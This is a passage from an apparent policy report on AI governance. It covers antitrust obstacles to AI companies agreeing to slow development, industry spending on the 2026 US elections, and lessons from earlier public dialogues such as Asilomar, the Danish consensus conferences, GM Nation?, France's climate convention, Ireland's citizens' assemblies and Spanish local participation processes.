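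Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the US government to mediate, or at least to grant a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety requirements but said his company did not need to wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. Companies can probably share information about a dangerous flaw without a waiver, but it would probably be legally riskier for them to agree not to release stronger models before a certain date.

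In 2014, government antitrust officials made a similar distinction for cybersecurity, saying that companies were unlikely to get into trouble for sharing technical information about attacks as long as they did not share prices or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this policy as a model for AI but notes that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

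Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from competition. Some lawmakers and smaller companies share this worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern.

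In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety should get special protection. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but that guidance from officials would help. The Justice Department could, for example, issue a business review letter, in which it tells companies in advance how it views a specific plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for rules that suppress competition.

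Another expert thought the law might leave less room than this suggests. Officials who approved a slowdown would have to weigh its safety benefits against the harm to competition, and the expert argued that a Supreme Court decision may forbid this. In that case, the Court refused to let professional engineers ban competitive bidding on safety grounds. If the expert is right, favorable guidance could reassure companies about the officials who wrote it but would not protect them from a private lawsuit like the one in September.

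Antitrust law therefore makes it hard for AI companies to agree on the pace of development, but it is a weak excuse for not discussing safety at all. A law requiring every company to meet the same standard would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

### Money for elections

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who writes such a law. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in donations to industry-affiliated groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic and several executives and investors.

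Much of this money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. The figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and, for Meta, from the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

| Group | Amount | Donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
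| Leading the Future | $125 million raised | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and others | A single, lighter national set of rules |
| Public First Action | $80 million raised | Anthropic gave half | More government oversight |
| Two groups set up by Meta | $65 million announced | Meta | Influence on state elections |

The industry is therefore spending on both sides of the debate about regulation, but more on the side that favors lighter rules. The amounts in the table overlap with the Campaign Legal Center's total, so adding them to it would count some spending twice.

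Sledge (2026) tracked AI campaign spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises his figures. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million (42%) went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June. Nobody can say whether he would have won without the spending. He said it had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

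The networks were more cautious after the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and in late October Leading the Future had tens of millions of dollars left. Sledge links the change of tactics to the public's hostility to AI. He also found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

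Even when voters know who paid for an advertisement, they may not learn that the money is meant to influence AI regulation. The Los Angeles Times reported in February that Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as immigration and the economy that might not mention AI.

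## The record of public dialogue on earlier issues

Colorado's law and the companies' forums are too recent for anyone to know their long-term effects. Dialogues about genetic engineering, climate policy and constitutional change have had longer to produce results.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with the timing of public dialogue about technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could easily have limited cars, but nobody could foresee the smog and the sprawling suburbs. By 1970 these effects were well known, but millions of people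 had bought homes they could reach only by car.

People who discuss a technology early have to argue about guesses, but if they wait, the important choices may already have been made. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse, because some will turn out to be wrong.

### Genetic engineering, from Asilomar to GM Nation

In April 1974, soon after biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments. It also wanted the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, to set up an advisory committee, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*.

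In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the halt on some recombinant DNA experiments. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that the participants decided, though not unanimously, to let the research proceed under strict guidelines. Every experiment would need adequate physical containment (such as a sealed laboratory) and biological containment (such as bacteria that cannot survive outside one). The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the risks came to look smaller.

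Asilomar was a good response to Collingridge's dilemma, because the scientists chose strict rules that the NIH could loosen when it knew more. But they had the unusual advantages of being a small group, regulating their own experiments and, in many cases, depending on NIH grants. The wider public had no part in the decision.

Denmark gave lay people a much larger role. *The Danish Consensus Conference* describes a format in which 12 to 16 citizens prepare over two weekends, question witnesses at a public meeting and write a joint statement. The Wilson Center lists 24 consensus conferences that the Danish Board of Technology held between 1987 and 2005, on subjects from fishing to electronic surveillance. The Board organised them several months before parliament had to deal with an issue, according to the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences*.

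After the 1987 conference on gene technology, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme. The effects of other recommendations are harder to trace. In March 1999, 14 citizens spent four days considering genetically modified foods. They rejected a complete ban but asked for strict risk assessment, full information for consumers and protection against monopolies. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) found no information on whether these ideas had entered public policy, though that may only mean that nobody kept track.

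Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. He concluded that the conferences should assist the normal political process rather than replace it. In 2011 the government dissolved the Danish Board of Technology, which had organised the conferences, and a private foundation took over its work.

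Even when politicians follow a panel's advice, the advice may be wrong. The 1989 Danish conference was about food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs. The European Environment Agency later examined 88 alleged cases of governments regulating something harmless as a precaution and confirmed only four, including food irradiation.

In 2003 Britain held a debate on GM crops, called GM Nation?, that was open to everyone. The government had to decide whether to let farmers grow the crops commercially, and it promised to consider the views of lay people as well as experts. The debate began on 3 June and lasted about six weeks, with regional and local meetings and a website. By 11 July the organisers had received more than 17,000 questionnaires, according to Hansard's record of parliamentary answers, *HC Deb 18 July 2003 vol 409 cc840-1W* (2003).

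The final report found general unease and little support for growing GM crops soon, according to the Open University. The official evaluators then commissioned a survey of the wider public, in which 36% opposed GM food (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004), 13% were in favour and 39% were undecided (news report reproduced by the campaign group GMWatch in *Debates on GM criticised*). The debate had correctly identified widespread concern but overstated how common outright opposition was, as one would expect when people choose whether to take part.

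The evaluators also found serious flaws in how the organisers had designed and run the debate (*On evaluating the GM Nation?*). A committee of MPs thought the debate had too little money and called it "an opportunity missed" (GMWatch, *Government face GM debate criticism*, 2003). According to Just Food, many participants believed that the government had already decided to allow GM crops.

They were mostly wrong about that. In March 2004 the government refused to approve GM beet and oilseed rape and approved one GM maize with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew the maize within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents got nearly everything they wanted, but the debate was probably not the main reason. The government's decision on each crop matched the results of farm trials, in which fields of the GM beet and rape had supported less wildlife than conventional fields, while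 fields of the GM maize had supported more.

### Climate policy in France and referendums in Ireland

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had far more time and money. After mass protests against a carbon tax, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 people chosen by lot for fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They met over nine months from October 2019, with lawyers to help them draft laws, at a cost of €6.7 million (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022, *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*). Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filters" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them by regulation. The members made 149 proposals, and Macron committed to 146 of them, according to the International Energy Agency's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France*.

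Estimates vary of how many proposals from the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate the government adopted. Carbone 4's *Climate law analysis* found that 18 were adopted unchanged, 26 were not adopted at all, and the rest were adopted in part. The activists Bourdeaud and Ollivier give a lower figure of 15 in *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies?* A later study, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), found that the government had implemented 20%, or about 30 proposals, and another 51% in modified form.

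The later study may include measures that took longer to introduce, and people can disagree about how large a change must be to count as a modification. Even the highest figure is far below what "without filters" suggested. But the government acted in some way on about 70% to 80% of the proposals, which is more than the public complaints about a broken promise suggest.

Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more often to detailed proposals. On that evidence, the Swiss assembly's vaguer proposals on AI had poor prospects.

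The French convention had less success with the public. Giraudet and colleagues found that its members reached agreement but won little support outside the convention, and that they declined to put their proposals to a referendum. French organisers have since lowered expectations. When a convention on schools opened in 2025, its chair told the members that they would not be writing the law.

Ireland's assemblies are the best-known success. The Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. Its successor, the Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. Voters approved same-sex marriage in May 2015 and the legalisation of abortion in May 2018, as the two bodies had recommended. They rejected another of the Convention's proposals, a lower minimum age for presidential candidates.

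In *What happens after a citizens assembly* (politicalreform.ie, 2018), David Farrell, who led research on both the Convention and the Assembly, listed what had happened to all their recommendations. The government had rejected the Convention's advice on one of its ten topics, economic and social rights, and had apparently done nothing about another, women's participation in politics. Farrell saw at least some progress on the other eight, though on several this was only a promised referendum. The government had not yet responded to three of the Assembly's five reports, but two of those three were only a month old.

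Governments also changed what citizens had proposed. In 2013 the Convention wanted the constitution to promise carers "a reasonable level of support". The Irish Times (2024) complained that the government ignored this wording, and that a later government ignored a citizens' assembly on care. Voters rejected the government's own version in March 2024. According to DemNext's *What just happened in Ireland?*, Farrell wanted officials to be more open about how they choose which recommendations to put to a vote.

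### What happened to 571 proposals in Spain

Researchers tend to study famous assemblies, which may be unusual. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) sampled more systematically, drawing a varied set of 39 cases from lists of local participation processes in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid from 2007 to 2011. Some were participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a council's money. Others were strategic plans, advisory councils or one-off consultations.

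The researchers selected up to 20 proposals from each process. In 2014 they used official documents, press reports and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to each one. They counted a proposal as rejected if a council had accepted it but done nothing about it. They left out proposals on which important witnesses contradicted each other, which reduced the sample from 611 proposals to 571.

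Councils had fully implemented 36% of the proposals, partly implemented or modified about 32%, and rejected or abandoned the other 32%. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model of how the chances varied with the characteristics of the proposal and the process.

| Proposal or process | Fully implemented | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and officials both strongly supported the proposal | 46% | 20% |
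| At most one of them did | 17% | 50% |
| Low cost | 49% | 21% |
| High cost | 24% | 44% |
| Outside funding available | 49% | 21% |
| No outside funding | 31% | 36% |
| Fitted existing policy | 42% | 24% |
| Challenged existing policy | 26% | 40% |
| Came from a participatory budget | 51% | 19% |
| Came from another kind of process | 30% | 36% |
| Process had facilitators, outside consultants and good information | 45% | 23% |
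| Process had none of these | 24% | 44% |

A town's size, wealth and experience with public participation made no significant difference to which proposals its council chose. Font and colleagues conclude that councils cherry-pick proposals that are cheap and that they already like.

The overall success rate is probably an overestimate. Font and colleagues point out that badly organised processes leave few records and so are underrepresented in the sample, and that many of the witnesses worked for the councils. Hindsight may also have exaggerated the importance of internal support, because officials who carried out a proposal are likely to remember having favoured it.

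The Spanish figures cannot be applied directly to national assemblies, because many of the local proposals were small. Giraudet and colleagues write that nearly 200 mini-publics have mostly had little effect, with Ireland an important exception. In a study of citizen participation in European climate policy, Griessler (2026) also found that governments adopted only some recommendations.

### Which conditions go with influence

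| Case | Who could act on the advice | What they had promised | Was the decision still open? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | The scientists and the NIH | No formal promise to the participants | Yes | Guidelines within 17 months |
| Danish conferences | Parliament | Nothing binding | Usually | Some influence, often hard to trace |
| GM Nation? | The government | To consider lay views | Yes, but many participants doubted it | Largely what participants wanted, probably for other reasons |
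| French convention | The president and parliament | To pass proposals on "without filters" | Yes | About a fifth implemented as proposed |
| Irish assemblies, 2012–18 | Parliament, then voters | A response | Yes | Two major reforms, and mixed results elsewhere |

A mandate from people with power seems to help, but all five cases had some kind of mandate, so they cannot show what happens without one. Their results also differed widely. A mandate may get recommendations to a minister without making the minister more likely to agree with them.

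How much a government promises does not predict the result. Macron promised the most, but his government changed or dropped most of the proposals. Irish governments promised less. According to the Citizens' Assembly's website, a parliamentary committee usually examines each report, and the government then says which recommendations it intends to accept. The government can still refuse, but this procedure makes a refusal visible, unlike the consultations on AI in Colombia and the United States.

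Funding may be a stronger commitment than a promise. In Spain, participatory budgets did best, and Font and colleagues suggest this is because councils had already set aside the funds and residents often monitored the work. An AI company or ministry could copy this by reserving a sum for safety research and letting a citizens' panel divide it.

Public dialogue can probably influence a decision only while it is still open, but openness alone is clearly not enough. The British decision was open in 2003, but the Open University's account describes the debate as rushed and too late in the day. Participants who suspect that they are wasting their time may also put in less effort or stay away.

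The evidence that public dialogue changes policy is strongest for proposals that are inexpensive and already welcome. In Spain, proposals were more likely to be adopted if they cost little and had support within government. The French government preferred incentives to rules. Public support helped in Ireland, where large majorities voted to allow same-sex marriage and abortion. This is discouraging for people who want AI companies to slow down, because a slowdown would be expensive and would challenge what companies and governments are already doing.

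### Whether the authorities would have acted anyway

Authorities often start a dialogue about something they already plan to do. Suppose a council carries out 36 of 100 proposals from residents, the same rate as in the Spanish study. If the council had already planned 30 of those 36, the dialogue added only six, but the adoption rate is still 36%. Font and colleagues acknowledge that many successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without the residents.

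A reader who commented on Farrell's article raised the same doubt about Ireland. The reader argued that the assemblies merely gave the government cover for referendums that junior coalition partners had demanded, since acting on its own initiative would have upset its conservative members. The reader offers no direct evidence, but the Convention did come from an agreement between two coalition parties. Even if the reader is right, the assemblies mattered, because they made it easier for politicians to hold votes they might otherwise have avoided.

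According to *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies*, Poland's first citizens' assemblies, held in Gdansk in 2016 and 2017, initially appeared to have a large effect on policy, but a closer look made this much less certain.

Researchers can look for proposals that nobody in power was considering beforehand. Averchenkova and colleagues found several in France, which is better evidence of influence than the 20% adoption rate. The French government had also convened the citizens because its own carbon tax had failed, so it was not simply seeking approval for a finished plan. Firmer evidence would require comparing similar towns with and without a dialogue, preferably with the lot deciding which towns hold one. Researchers could at least ask officials to write down their plans before the citizens meet.

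### How AI differs

Speed is the most obvious difference. The French convention first met in October 2019, and parliament adopted the resulting climate law 22 months later, in August 2021. The software work that AI agents can handle would grow nine- to 45-fold in that time at the UN panel's rate of one doubling every four to seven months. The AI systems that citizens heard evidence about at the start would be long out of date by the time the law passed.

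AI companies replace their models often and can change a chatbot's behaviour far more cheaply than a country can rebuild its suburbs. This makes some mistakes easier to correct than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. Open-weight models are an exception, because a company cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

Private ownership makes Asilomar hard to repeat. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. Companies already dominate development of the most advanced AI. The NIH could make its guidelines a condition of its grants, but no public agency pays for enough of OpenAI's or Anthropic's research to do the same. Berg's colleagues also had no rival products to sell, unlike the companies that kept building AI after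 the 2023 pause letter.

International competition makes it riskier for a country to act alone. Ireland could change its abortion law without worrying that another country would gain an advantage, but governments do worry about this with AI. Climate policy also raises fears about competitors, so the difference is one of degree. Competition matters most for proposals to limit the most advanced models. A council that asks residents whether its schools should use AI tutors faces a decision much more like those in the Spanish study, and it can carry out the answer itself.
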